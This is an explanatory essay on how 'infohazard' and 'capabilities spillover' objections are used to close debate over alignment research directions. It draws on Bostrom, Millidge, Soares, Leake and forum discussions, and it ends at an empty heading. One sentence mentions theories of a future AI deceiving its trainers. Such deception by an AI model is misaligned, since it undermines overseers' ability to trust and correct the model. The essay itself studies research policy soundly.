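# Infohazard and capabilities-spillover labels as a way of closing debate on alignment research directions

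## What the two labels claim

Alignment research is the effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. When groups in this field choose which research directions to pursue, most objections concern a direction's cost or promise. But people also object that an idea is an *infohazard*, meaning that it could cause harm if it spread, or that a project has *capabilities spillover*, meaning that work intended to make AI safer would also help people build more powerful AI. Both objections are sometimes correct, but they are hard to argue with because a person who believes them has a reason to withhold the details.

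In a hypothetical example of how the labels come up, a researcher at a small alignment group proposes six months of work on how language models plan several steps ahead, hoping to catch plans that a model does not write down. The research lead says this is an infohazard because the results would mostly help people who train stronger models, and that the group cannot discuss it. When the researcher asks how the results would help them, the lead says the answer is itself the dangerous part. The project never starts, and the researcher doesn't know whether the lead has spotted a specific danger or just prefers another project.

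The lead made a *hazard claim*, a statement, with or without reasons, that an idea is an infohazard or has harmful capabilities spillover. The claim was also a *hazard label* because the lead used it to settle the question and withheld the reasons. Whether the lead was right depends first on what "infohazard" and "capabilities spillover" mean, and people in the field have not always used these terms in the same way.

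### Infohazard and exfohazard

"Infohazard" is short for "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He had already used the term in a 2009 draft. The definition covers information that hurts the person who learns it, such as the news, told to a mother on her deathbed, that her son has died. It also covers information that is harmless to read but could be used to cause harm, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, which a reader could use to make the pathogen.

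Bostrom's definition of an information hazard does not imply that the information should be suppressed. He left open how common such harms are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, and he thought that in many cases it is best to ignore the hazard.

In informal use, "infohazard" drifted towards cases like the deathbed one, and alignment groups then adopted it for cases like the pathogen one. In July 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* that the word had picked up "strange and mystical connotations" from its use for information that harms the person who learns it. He wanted to keep the word for that sense, with a spoiler for a half-read novel as his standard example, and to find another word for information that society would rather nobody had. A cheap recipe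 for making nuclear weapons from household materials, for example, would not hurt the average person who learned it and might even be useful to them, but it would leave everyone else worse off.

The difference matters in an argument because a hearer can accept a danger to themselves and ask to be told anyway, but cannot consent for the other people who would be at risk if the information spread. The researcher in the invented exchange therefore cannot waive the lead's objection, however willing they are to take a chance.

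Yudkowsky first liked a reader's suggestion, "outfohazard", but kept turning it into "exfohazard" in his mind. An exfohazard is information that is safe or useful for those who hold it but harmful if it gets out to others. A commenter in the discussion *Publishing alignment research and exfohazards* on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the argument about alignment takes place, defined it more briefly as information that should not leak. The word caught on only in part. One reader who replied to Yudkowsky's post had never met "exfohazard" and thought it fair to leave "infohazard" to Bostrom and others who used it in his broad sense, such as people in biodefence. Another reader used "exfohazard" a lot.

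LessWrong's entry *Information Hazards* still covers both senses, and the posts listed under it show the same unevenness. Two weeks after Yudkowsky's complaint, the alignment company Conjecture published its secrecy rules under the title "Internal Infohazard Policy". By December 2022 Thane Ruthenis was using "exfohazard" in a post title, and a year later another user linked to Beren Millidge's critique of how the community handles the concept.

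When people in alignment groups say "infohazard", they usually mean an exfohazard, specifically an idea that could speed up progress in AI capabilities (the range and difficulty of the tasks AI systems can do). The nearest category in Bostrom's typology is a development hazard, where progress in a field gives people new powers that turn out to be harmful, regardless of who is competing with whom. His example was the physics that led to the atomic bomb.

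### Capabilities spillover and differential technological development

Capabilities spillover occurs when safety work helps make AI more powerful. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls this "capabilities externalities" and explains it with three models. A team starts with model A and wants a better score on a safety test. It can produce model B, which scores higher on the test but is otherwise no more capable than A, or model C, which scores higher partly because it is more intelligent overall. The added general ability in model C is the externality.

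One example is *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on reward modelling, in which developers train one model to predict what human judges will prefer and then use its predictions to train another. Its stated motive is safety, because better reward models should help with tasks whose goals are hard to specify, including alignment research. The paper also acknowledges that further improvement in reward modelling may make state-of-the-art systems more capable, and so hasten the risk it aims to reduce. The term was still in use in 2026, when the economist Li Gan included "capability spillovers" in a mathematical model of how an AI company should divide its computing power, reasoning that legitimate safety research can advance capability (*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*).

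The worry about spillover draws on an older idea, *differential technological development*, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The textbook page *Safety and General Capabilities* applies it to AI by advising safety researchers to watch the externalities of their work and to accelerate safety more than anything else. Anomaly detection, for example, flags inputs unlike the model's training data so that the system can stop or call for help. Ordinary image classifiers tend to get better at this as they become more accurate, so some of the progress comes from general capability gains. But *X-Risk Analysis* plots detection performance against accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and finds methods that advance safety relative to capability by improving detection without much change in accuracy.

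A project can have some spillover and still favour safety, because spillover is the amount by which it advances capabilities, while differential development compares that amount with the gain in safety. Someone who objects that "this will advance capabilities" hasn't said by how much, or how much safety will improve. *X-Risk Analysis* asks researchers to measure gains on both their safety metric and tests that track general ability, though it advises more cautious researchers to avoid capability gains altogether.

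### Why safety work and capabilities work share methods

The overlap exists because many things people want from a safe system are also things they want from a good one. For example, *X-Risk Analysis* notes that a more truthful model may be more accurate, better calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right) or more honest. Accuracy is a general capability, so someone who makes a model more truthful by increasing its knowledge has done capabilities work, even if they describe it as safety work.

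Human feedback has a similar problem. Developers collect people's preferences among a model's answers and train it to give answers they like. This looks like safety work if the aim is to teach the model human values. But users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences over summaries or computer code also makes the model better at writing them. *X-Risk Analysis* suggests modelling more durable values instead, such as moral principles or goods like friendship and knowledge.

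Methods that improve capabilities can also improve safety. Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data, improves both accuracy and several measures of robustness. A better internal model of the world helps a system get more done and may help it foresee and avoid side effects.

Some safety methods share much less with capabilities work. *Representation Engineering* (2023) describes ways of reading and adjusting what goes on inside a trained model, and argues that this does not broadly improve general capabilities, because the underlying model stays fixed while researchers steer its behaviour. This is the researchers' own claim, and readers might dispute it, but it names the mechanism, so they would know what to dispute.

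A method that serves both safety and capabilities research may not help them equally. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) finds that AI systems that do AI research could speed up both, but that safety may gain less because it is harder to measure. Outside observers also can't always tell the two kinds of research apart. Gan notes that a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capabilities research.

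### An idea that nearly everyone would withhold

In another hypothetical case, a small alignment team accidentally discovers an unpublished way to train the most advanced models for a tenth of the usual cost. If the team published it, companies that can now afford one such model could afford ten, or one far larger. Groups that could never afford one would start competing. Nobody would better understand how to control the resulting models. Someone who thinks faster AI progress is good on balance might publish the method, but almost everyone who went into alignment because that progress frightens them would keep it quiet.

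Nonlinear, an incubator for projects aimed at the long-term future, collected advice on information hazards that gives two tests for such a case. They are potency, or how large an effect the information could have, and rarity, or whether other people already know it or soon will. The cheap training method is potent. Keeping quiet about it gains time as long as nobody else is close to finding it, but would gain very little if three companies were a month away.

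The team may also have good reasons not to explain itself here. Bostrom distinguished a data hazard, where specifics such as a blueprint are dangerous, from an idea hazard, where the general idea is enough for a developer who can work out the rest. Merely showing that something is possible can help others repeat it. He also described an attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a promising area does harm even if everything in it is already public. A team that announced "we are withholding a tenfold saving in training cost" would have told its competitors that there was a saving to find. An honest and careful person may therefore apply a hazard label without giving reasons, and from the outside this looks the same as the lead's answer in the first exchange.

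### Three instructions in one word

The lead's answer prevented publication of the idea, ended discussion of it within the group and stopped the project. "Do not publish this", "do not discuss this with colleagues" and "do not work on this" are separate instructions. Nonlinear distinguishes between them in its list of possible responses. A group can develop an idea and hold it back for now, share part of it, share it with chosen people, or avoid developing it.

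The case for not publishing is that publication reaches everyone, including the people one would least like to reach, and nobody can take it back. Because these concerns are about readers outside the group, a team can withhold ideas from publication and still carry on with its research. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), which tests AI systems by looking for contradictions in their answers, was open about withholding ideas: "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." The team still went ahead with the project and published the evaluation method.

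The claim that an idea would do great harm if it got out supports "do not discuss this with colleagues" only with a further premise about how likely the colleagues are to let it out. Suppose each person who knows the idea has an independent chance $p$ of letting it out. With $n$ people who know, the chance that it escapes is $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the risk is about 5 percent with five people and above 99 percent with 500. Publication makes it certain. The expected harm from a conversation among five is therefore about a twentieth of the expected harm from publication, and it has to be weighed against what the colleagues might contribute, including the discovery that the idea does not work or is not dangerous.

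A twentieth of the harm of a catastrophe can still be too much, and $p$ may be higher than people like to think. In the discussion of *Publishing alignment research and exfohazards*, one participant doubted that any vetted private forum could keep out a determined government, so a restricted circle might leak its secrets only to the most capable and dangerous outsiders. That is a real reason for silence even among colleagues, but it depends on the risk of leaks, so the lead would need some view of how likely they are.

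Telling a group not to work on something requires a stronger argument than telling it to keep the results secret. Bostrom's discussion of military research describes conditions under which stopping the work would be right. Because inventions leak, a country far ahead of its rivals may only speed up everyone's progress towards deadlier weapons by inventing more. The United States might hold back from developing electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics, because it depends on electronics more than its adversaries do. The same argument applies to AI only if the results will get out whatever the group decides, and if they will help people building stronger systems more than people trying to make systems safe. The need for secrecy does not establish either condition, and the better a group is at keeping results secret, the weaker this reason for never producing them. A lead who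 trusts the group's secrecy and still wants the project stopped needs another reason, such as that the group itself would use the results to build something dangerous, or that the safety benefit is too small to be worth anyone's time.

Two papers warn about a related danger, the misuse of alignment methods, but neither concludes that alignment research should stop. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) rejects a halt because poorly aligned systems already hurt people and more autonomous ones could do much more harm. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that a higher risk of catastrophic misuse is not enough reason by itself to give up on alignment. It proposes that technical papers include a short assessment of their dual-use risks, and that researchers look for safety methods that don't require fine-grained control over a model's behaviour.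 A research group could respond to capabilities spillover in the same way, by changing how it does a project instead of dropping it.

Someone who stops a project can still explain why. Nonlinear's notes recommend describing a danger more abstractly to avoid sharing its specifics, since the argument often still works. The lead could have told the researcher that the planning project was likely to produce a general training method, and left out the details of the method. Even that may reveal something if the danger is an attention hazard, but it would have given the researcher a claim to answer.

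## Why a hazard label is hard to rebut

### How a label stops an argument

After the lead stopped the planning project, the researcher could try to save it in several ways. If the dangerous result has already been published, the researcher could point to the paper, since dropping the project would no longer protect much. If the result depends on a training trick that fails on large models, an experiment could show that. The researcher could also argue that the trick might work but wouldn't help anyone build a stronger system. But because the lead won't say what the danger is, the researcher can't make any of these arguments.

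If a lead won't say why a project is hazardous, the researcher gains little by guessing. Suppose the researcher asks whether the worry is that other companies would turn the results into a training method. If the lead said "no" to wrong guesses and refused to answer only the right one, the refusal would confirm it, so a careful lead refuses to answer any of them. The researcher can still argue against the most likely guess, but the lead can always reply, truthfully or not, that the real reason is something else.

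A critic who knows the content may also prove less than they expect by pointing out that it is already public. Steven Byrnes, commenting on MadHatter's *My Mental Model of Infohazards* (2023), disputed the view that widely known information can't be very dangerous. A simple recipe for a new pandemic, for instance, would be dangerous however many people had it. Prior publication shows that keeping quiet gains little, which answers "we must not publish this", but it doesn't show that the idea is harmless.

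Asking to hear the idea can also look careless, even before anyone has established that there is a danger, because if the lead is right, every extra person who knows it adds some chance of a leak. Disagreeing in public can look worse. In one online discussion, a commenter replied to someone who had argued openly for treating a suspected infohazard more casually. The commenter granted that the arguments had merit but thought that posting them was itself a rather unilateral act, and advised talking the doubts through privately with people who were more worried. This is reasonable advice if those people are willing to talk, but it lets them decide whether the discussion happens.

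One participant in a discussion of exfohazards suggested that researchers shouldn't share what they learn from other alignment researchers if it would be exfohazardous under someone else's worldview, even if they think that worldview is wrong. Another participant called this a terrible policy. He said that if Alice told him about her research, he couldn't tell anyone about it if Bob, who had nothing to do with it, thought it was dangerous, and that some people think nearly everything is exfohazardous. Such a rule would let the most worried person decide for everyone without having to explain why.

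Eventually people stop raising the subject. Some agree with the lead, some don't know enough to form an opinion, and some disagree but don't want to seem reckless. Someone who joins the group a year later learns only that the lead called the project dangerous and that nobody objected. The lead may also take the silence as agreement.

An author may also take silence as permission to publish. In *Commentless downvoting is not a good way to fight infohazards*, a LessWrong user asked readers whether a research project was too dangerous to publish. The user planned to look for somewhere to publish it if nobody raised a hazard, and to stop asking LessWrong if readers downvoted the post without explanation. The user argued that anyone who polices infohazards has a duty to keep the silencing to a minimum, and that people who won't accept this duty shouldn't do the job. Worried readers also had a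 practical reason to explain themselves, because an author who stops asking may publish without hearing the warning.

### Millidge's account of the incentives

A hazard label can be hard to rebut even when everyone acts in good faith. Beren Millidge, an alignment researcher who had worked at Conjecture, argued in a 2023 essay that ordinary social incentives make the problem worse. He entered the field fairly convinced that dangerous ideas should stay secret, but changed his mind after seeing how the norm worked in practice. He still thinks someone who finds a new way to make training a hundred times faster should generally not share it. For most of the essay, he assumes that people are making honest mistakes.

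Millidge's main complaint is that hazard claims get no feedback. A person who keeps an idea secret never hears from the outsider who tried it three years ago or who can see at once why it fails. Hearing an idea is often not enough to judge it, because machine learning is full of clever ideas that didn't work or didn't scale, and of ideas that sounded stupid and worked very well. Somebody has to run the experiment, but careful experiments take a lot of time, and people in alignment often look down on this kind because it counts as capabilities work. So the idea remains what Millidge calls "big, if true", and the person keeping it secret treats it as true.

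The same reasoning leads people to skip the literature search. If you think an idea is too dangerous to pursue, you may see little point in spending days checking whether someone has already published it. Millidge grants that this may be rational for the individual. But a person who never checks will come to believe that dangerous new ideas are easy to have, and will expect the next one to be dangerous too.

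Millidge reports that people told him many times that they had an idea which might substantially advance capabilities. When he later learned what the idea was, he recognised it as something that had been in the public literature for several years. The evidence that it worked was usually mixed, which was why few people used it and why the person who had reinvented it hadn't heard of it. He adds that even a real gap in the literature may not be an opportunity. Academics find it hard to publish negative results, so several doctoral students may have already tried and abandoned an obvious but unpublished idea.

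Claiming to have an infohazard also brings social rewards, because it implies that the person is clever enough to have had a powerful idea and responsible enough to keep it quiet. If the idea is worthless, nobody finds out, so there is no penalty for overclaiming. Millidge contrasts secret ideas with shares, whose price falls when traders who think they are overpriced bet against them. Nobody can bet against a secret idea, so its reputation stays too high. In an analogy he admits is highly uncharitable, he imagines socialist intellectuals at a party who all say they have billion-dollar startup ideas but are too principled to build the companies. Some of them might be right, but a listener has little reason to think so.

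Inside an organisation, access to restricted material also becomes a sign of trust and importance, because senior people see more of it, decide what counts as restricted, and choose who works on the restricted projects. Millidge thinks this control usually goes to people with status rather than to those skilled at judging hazards. People who can't tell colleagues what they are working on become isolated and lose the casual conversations in which they would have noticed their own mistakes. They may also conclude that their employer doesn't trust them, which Millidge finds odd, since an alignment group presumably hired them because it trusted them.

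Millidge's argument about leaders is the part of his essay most relevant to research directions. If a leader says that a decision rests on considerations too dangerous to share, nobody can question it. Members may defend a group's basic assumptions in the same way, by saying that there are good but secret reasons to believe them. Millidge thinks this encourages groupthink. He assumes good faith in the rest of the essay, but here he warns that a cynical leader could use secrecy to keep people from comparing notes about bad behaviour, to get them to obey orders that look wrong, or to threaten whistleblowers. He names no person or organisation that did these things. Jessica Taylor's 2021 account of her time at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises related worries about secrecy.

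The essay reports one insider's experience. Millidge doesn't say how many ideas he heard about, and he describes none of them. His sample may also lean towards harmless ideas, because people are more willing to reveal an idea once they have stopped worrying about it, and someone with a truly dangerous one might never have told him. His observations show that false alarms happened, and in his experience often, but not what share of all hazard claims were false.

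When a user linked the essay on LessWrong, one reader could not picture the ideas Millidge meant and asked for examples. Another reader, who said they were not an insider, had heard that people at Conjecture came up with chain-of-thought prompting and classed it as infohazardous shortly before papers describing it appeared. This second-hand account may be wrong. Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The same reader thought this would be obvious to any schoolteacher.

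If the story is true, it only partly fits Millidge's account. The technique works well, so anyone who thought it was powerful was right, but secrecy would have gained very little time. The story also weakens his argument that simple gaps in the literature are usually places where people have tried and failed, since simple and powerful ideas sometimes go unpublished for a year and a half. Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the paper on the technique came out 19 months after the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and showed that a model already released to the public could do much more than people had thought.

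### How often a flagged idea would be hazardous

A colleague who can't check a particular hazard label can still ask how often such labels are right. That depends on both how common hazardous ideas are and how careful the labeller is. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a group has 1,000 ideas, of which 30 are hazardous. A labeller flags 90 percent of the hazardous ideas, which is 27, and 20 percent of the 970 harmless ones, which is 194. Only 27 of the 221 flagged ideas, or about 12 percent, are hazardous. Most of the labels are wrong even though the labeller catches most of the hazards, because there are far more harmless ideas than hazardous ones.

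If $f$ is the share of harmless ideas that the labeller flags, the share of flagged ideas that are hazardous is

$$\frac{27}{27+970f}.$$

Suppose other people review the flagged ideas and, by finding the old papers and failed experiments, cut the false-alarm rate from 20 percent to 5 percent without clearing any real hazards. Only about 49 harmless ideas remain flagged, and the share of flagged ideas that are hazardous rises to about 36 percent. The incentives described in Millidge's essay would instead raise the false-alarm rate. If flagging ideas earns respect and carries no penalty, the labeller might flag half of the harmless ones, and only about 5 percent of the labels would be right.

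| Harmless ideas flagged | Number of false alarms | All flagged ideas | Share that are hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 485 | 512 | about 5% |
| 20% | 194 | 221 | about 12% |
| 5% | about 49 | about 76 | about 36% |

A label is still evidence, because it raises the chance that an idea is hazardous from 3 percent to about 12 percent. Of the 779 unlabelled ideas, only three are hazardous, or about 0.4 percent, so it would be foolish to treat the two groups alike. But it would also be a mistake to treat a labelled idea as a known danger, which people easily do when nobody checks the labels afterward. A group that never checks can't work out its false-alarm rate, so it can't tell which row of the table applies to it.

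A 12 percent chance that a flagged idea is hazardous may be more than enough reason not to publish it. Suppose publishing an idea brings one unit of benefit, and a hazardous idea does $H$ units of harm if published. Publishing all 221 flagged ideas would bring 221 units of benefit and $27H$ units of harm, so the group should hold them back if $H$ is above roughly 8. An idea that might bring forward a catastrophe could easily do eight times as much harm as an ordinary paper does good, so withholding such an idea is sensible even though it is probably harmless.

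Discussing the flagged ideas inside the group is less risky than publishing them. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that five people know an idea and there is about a 5 percent chance that one of them lets it out. The expected harm from discussing all 221 ideas is $27 \times 0.05 \times H$, or $1.35H$. If the discussion works as well as the review above, it clears about 145 harmless ideas, which the group can publish for 145 units of benefit. The discussion is worth having until $H$ reaches a little over 100. When the harm is between 8 and 100 times the benefit, the group should keep the flagged ideas unpublished and continue to debate them.

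Above that range, the argument for keeping quiet also applies to sharing with colleagues, and many people in alignment think the worst outcomes are far above it. The result also depends heavily on reviewers not clearing a real hazard. If $H$ is 100, publishing one hazardous idea by mistake would cancel more than two-thirds of what the review gained. A group with poor reviewers or careless colleagues may do better to keep quiet.

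But a labeller can make any calculation like this come out in their favour by claiming a large enough harm, and colleagues who can't see the idea can't check that claim either. They can at least ask how large and how likely the harm is supposed to be, and how many people could safely hear the idea. A lead can often give rough answers without describing it.

### What readers of the critique replied

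Noosphere89 linked to Millidge's essay in December 2023, in a post whose final title was *The problems with the concept of an infohazard as used by the LW community*. Some readers thought the title missed the point. One commenter agreed with Millidge that infohazards exist and took his real claim to be that alignment people keep too many things secret, which might be true or false. The commenter also thought that infohazards are hard for everyone to judge, because it means guessing how technology will develop, and that a person can be bad at this for a very long time without noticing. That supports Millidge's complaint about feedback, but it applies equally to people who are too relaxed about infohazards, since someone who publishes a harmful idea may never learn what it led to.

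Other replies criticized his view of how science works. Millidge thinks that alignment culture expects a lone genius to solve the problem, when progress in nearly every field comes from many people building on each other's work. He argues that if later advances had been shared only with people who were machine learning experts in 2012, almost everyone who has contributed since would have been shut out. He also doubts that a small circle of trusted insiders could replace open criticism. He expects that they would soon have too many requests to judge, and that most of the insights the field needs will come from people outside the circle.

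One commenter answered that a few compact ideas generate most of the later work in a field, and that a small number of people can find those ideas. Another gave Claude Shannon's information theory as an example. Several laboratories were close to the transistor when Bell Labs invented it, but the commenter knew of nobody who was close to Shannon's central results. A sceptic pointed out that Ralph Hartley had published on the transmission of information in 1928, and asked what practical task would have been delayed by at least five years without Shannon. The defender named efficient error-correcting codes, the first of which came from a man who shared an office with Shannon.

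They didn't settle the question, but the answer bears on Nonlinear's test of rarity. Keeping quiet about an idea like Shannon's could delay dangerous systems by years, but for an idea like the transistor the delay could be only a few months. These examples don't help a group tell which kind of idea it has, and the people best placed to judge are often outsiders who know what other laboratories are working on.

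Another reply argued from Millidge's own premise that if progress takes large numbers of people, an idea held by a small group is much safer than one everyone has, because the small group can't do much with it. Commenters with related arguments thought the relative speed of alignment and capabilities research matters more than the total amount of alignment knowledge. Capabilities researchers far outnumber alignment researchers, by ten to a hundred times on one commenter's estimate, so an insight useful to both fields may strengthen AI systems before anyone uses it to control them. On this view, secrecy is inefficient but is one of the few advantages a small community has.

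The commenter who gave that estimate suggested that a person with an untested capabilities idea should ask whether keeping it quiet would delay capabilities by more months than the secrecy procedures would delay alignment. They should also ask how sure they are that the idea has no important use in alignment. The comparison requires an estimate of how much secrecy would slow alignment, which a group that mentions only the danger leaves out. When there are many capabilities researchers, more people can exploit a published idea, but more are also likely to find it themselves, so keeping it secret delays capabilities less.

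Millidge wants evidence that an idea works on real systems at scale, among other conditions, before anyone calls it an infohazard. The most detailed reply came from an alignment researcher who thinks a lot about neuroscience, and who thought this test would miss some of the most important cases. In a world with aeroplanes but no rockets, the first rocket parts wouldn't improve any aeroplane, and the rockets wouldn't work for a long time, but the parts would still be progress towards a rocket. Research on how the brain works might be similar, because a finding could matter a great deal without producing anything impressive by itself.

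The same commenter pointed out that the danger of saying something depends on who says it. An unknown person who announces the next great shift in AI is probably harmless even if they are right, because people make such announcements all the time and nobody listens. A famous researcher who says it in a keynote, or who releases working code, might do harm. The commenter would therefore first ask what a person is deciding to say, to whom and in what setting.

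### Holding back an idea and being told to drop one

The neuroscience-minded commenter's last argument is the best defence of keeping quiet. Suppose you have an idea that may help both capabilities and safety, and you expect capabilities researchers to discover and publish it anyway before AI becomes transformative. You could keep it to yourself and work on something else until they do. If there is plenty of other useful alignment work, you lose little by waiting. And if the idea turns out to be wrong, you have avoided wasting time on it.

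The argument relies on reasoning that *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* sets out with a toy game. Players unlock technologies one after another, and each technology comes faster when they already have its prerequisites. Whether a piece of research does good or harm depends on what else people have unlocked and what it leads to next. An idea that is harmful to publish today could be useful in two years, so waiting can make sense even when the idea has some value for safety.

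This works well for a person deciding about their own idea. They know what it is, so they can look for it in new papers and notice when waiting no longer protects anything. They can pick the next most useful project for someone with their skills. They can also change their mind without anyone's permission if a colleague says something that makes the danger seem smaller.

The researcher who has to drop the planning project can do very little of this. They don't know which result the lead is worried about, so they can't tell when somebody else has published it. The instruction therefore has no natural end, and a year's delay can become a permanent ban without anyone deciding that it should. The lead may believe that equally good work is available elsewhere, but the researcher may have spent years learning how to study planning and be much less useful on another project. If the lead is wrong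 about that, the researcher and whoever would have used the results bear most of the loss.

A research direction can produce many results, so ending it loses more than withholding a single idea does. Six months of work on planning might produce one result that helps people train stronger models and several that help people catch hidden plans. Ending the project would lose all of them, including results nobody has thought of yet. The commenter's argument also assumed that other people would make the same discoveries anyway. If capabilities researchers have no interest in detecting hidden plans, nobody else will publish that part of the work, and the group could wait forever.

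The defence could still cover the lead's decision if the lead said more. The lead might explain that they expect two companies to publish the dangerous part within a year, that the group should return to planning then, and that the researcher would be more useful on a specific project in the meantime. The researcher could then argue that a year is too optimistic or that the other project is worth less, and both would know when to revisit the decision.

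## When "it advances capabilities" counts against a research direction

Suppose the lead had instead justified stopping the planning project by saying that research on how models plan would help companies train stronger models. The researcher can respond more fully to this spillover objection than to a hazard label, because the lead can name the project and the worry, colleagues can join the argument, and anyone can ask which companies would use the results and for what.

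The lead can only guess at the size of the harm, which depends on whether other developers would adopt the results, how soon they would have found them anyway, and how much an earlier arrival of powerful AI would reduce the chance of making it safe. The researcher can't see the evidence behind a hazard label but can see the evidence behind a spillover objection. Even then, the lead and the researcher can still disagree about what will happen and have no way to show who is right.

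People usually defend a project that advances capabilities by saying that it helps alignment more, which seems to be what differential technological development recommends. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) that such projects usually do more harm than good.

### Soares's argument about serial time

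Soares asks readers to imagine that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of those person-years into five-year pieces and work on them all at once, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 come in four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them. Researchers can work on all four at the same time, but the whole job still takes at least 25 years.

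Now suppose AGI is 26 years away, and a project would complete all 900 person-years of the parallel work but bring AGI forward by two years. The project would do 90 percent of the alignment work and use up less than 8 percent of the time, but AGI would arrive after 24 years, and the slow pieces take 25. Nobody could make up the two lost years, but 180 people could have done the parallel work without the project, in any five of the 26 years.

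If $T$ is the number of years until AGI, $d$ is the number of years by which the project shortens that time, and $S$ is the length of the longest serial piece, the project turns success into failure when

$$T-d < S \le T.$$

With Soares's numbers, that means a serial piece longer than 24 years but no longer than 26. The table shows what happens for other lengths, assuming the field has enough people to finish the parallel work either way.

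| Longest serial piece | Done in 26 years? | Done in 24 years? | Effect of losing two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | yes | yes | none, with 14 years to spare |
| 20 years | yes | yes | none, with 4 years to spare |
| 25 years | yes | no | success becomes failure |
| 30 years | no | no | none, since it was already too late |

If the field is short of people, the conclusion can reverse. Suppose the longest serial piece takes 20 years and, without the project, researchers would finish only 800 of the 900 person-years of parallel work before AGI arrives. The project then makes success possible, and stopping it because of its spillover would cause the field to fail.

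Nobody knows the serial length. If it were equally likely to be anything from 10 to 40 years (an invented range), losing two years would lower the chance of finishing in time from about 53 percent to 47 percent. Losing one week would lower it by about 0.06 percentage points. A small improvement in alignment could make up for a lost week but not two lost years.

The bottom row of the table describes a world in which the lost time makes no difference, and Soares's median forecast for AGI was less than decades away. But he expected that if people succeed, it will probably be because they had more time than that. In those cases the extra years matter, provided somebody spends them on the serial work. If the lead stops the planning project and nobody starts on the slow pieces, the group won't use the time it saved.

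Soares thinks the slow pieces are mostly theory. He compares them to general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have produced without spending years rethinking the basic concepts. Sometimes a field has to train a new generation in a half-right framework before anyone finds a better one. Observing how current models behave is much easier to divide among many researchers. In his view, people who say their work produces two units of alignment progress for each unit of capabilities progress are usually giving up serial time to get more work that was never the bottleneck.

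### Disputes about the model

One reader of *A note about differential technological development* wanted Soares to give numbers for real projects. The reader wrote that nearly everything people do has some effect on when AGI arrives, and that other effects, such as those on the attitudes of the people who will build it, often matter more.

Another reader asked to apply the same model to capabilities research. If building AGI also has a slow serial part, and alignment researchers only help with the parallel part, then their spillover may not bring AGI forward at all. The reader guessed that Soares thinks little serial capabilities work remains. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives some reason to doubt that AI research is easy to divide. Two teams that discover the same algorithm achieve little more than one would, so extra effort speeds up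 progress only if it can be split into different useful tasks. The essay also notes that some steps in experiments have to wait for others. A spillover objection is therefore stronger if the project would shorten one of those serial steps.

The deepest disagreement is about whether alignment needs theoretical work that takes 25 years. One commenter suggested that rough practical methods might be good enough to align systems near human ability, which could then help align the next ones. This works only if those methods stay ahead of capabilities. Others pointed out that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, which are unusually serial, while engineering can speed up a great deal in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Readers discussing *Is AI safety research less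 parallelizable than AI research* traced the idea to Yudkowsky, and one pointed to an interview in which Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, appears to reject it.

So applying Soares's model to a project requires some view of how people will eventually solve alignment, and researchers with different agendas disagree about that.

### Leake's call to stop publishing

In 2024 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake argued for a much broader restriction. Leake thought nearly any idea about AI might be an exfohazard, and that alignment researchers should share such ideas only in private with people they trust. Since no good private channel existed, Leake advised them to keep their ideas to themselves, or to do something else with their time if that was too hard. They could still publish writing that helps people reason better or persuades capabilities researchers to stop.

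Like some of the commenters who answered Millidge, Leake starts by arguing that alignment researchers are badly outnumbered. Leake adds that they have less money and a harder task, since an aligned superintelligence is much harder to build than just any superintelligence. Leake also rejects the excuse that an idea is already public, citing what Bostrom called an attention hazard. Even if an idea is already widely known, there is no need to spread it slightly further.

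Leake asked whether an idea helps alignment more than capabilities, a test that Soares considers too lenient. Leake's advice is stricter in practice because Leake believes almost no idea passes. Leake also doesn't think it matters much how badly an idea fails, since even a small push is in the wrong direction.

A commenter who otherwise sympathised with Leake's critics made what may be the best argument for Leake's side. A method that makes AI do what its developers want in the short term may not keep a much more powerful system safe, but it does make AI easier to sell. Successful products attract investment in stronger systems, and the buyers and sellers don't pay for the risk those systems pose to everyone else. Safety work could therefore speed up AI even if capabilities researchers learned nothing from it.

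The critics mostly thought secrecy would hurt alignment research more than capabilities research. A capabilities researcher can change a model and see whether its prediction error falls. Someone with a theory about how a future AI might deceive its trainers has no such test, and depends much more on other people to find its mistakes. Another commenter said people can't think well about aligning AI while avoiding the subject of AI.

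One commenter also argued from the relative sizes of the two fields. Suppose capabilities researchers outnumber equally able safety researchers by ten to one. Even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities, total capabilities effort would rise by only a tenth. Accidental spillover should add far less. If a tenth of safety work also counted as capabilities work, for example, it would add about 1 percent. The commenter imagined that ending publication might slow safety research by half, which would be a very large loss to accept in order to avoid a 1 percent acceleration in capabilities.

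The calculation counts everyone's work about equally, but some ideas matter far more than others. A defender of Leake's post pointed to learning from human feedback, which came out of safety research and, in the defender's view, helped OpenAI turn an odd text predictor into a popular product. The commenter accepted that unusually powerful spillover would change the result but doubted that this was an example.

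Leake later explained that the post was meant partly to make people consider whether to publish, because many publish by default. Several critics could accept that point without agreeing that researchers should stop publishing.

### Ngo on the line between alignment and capabilities

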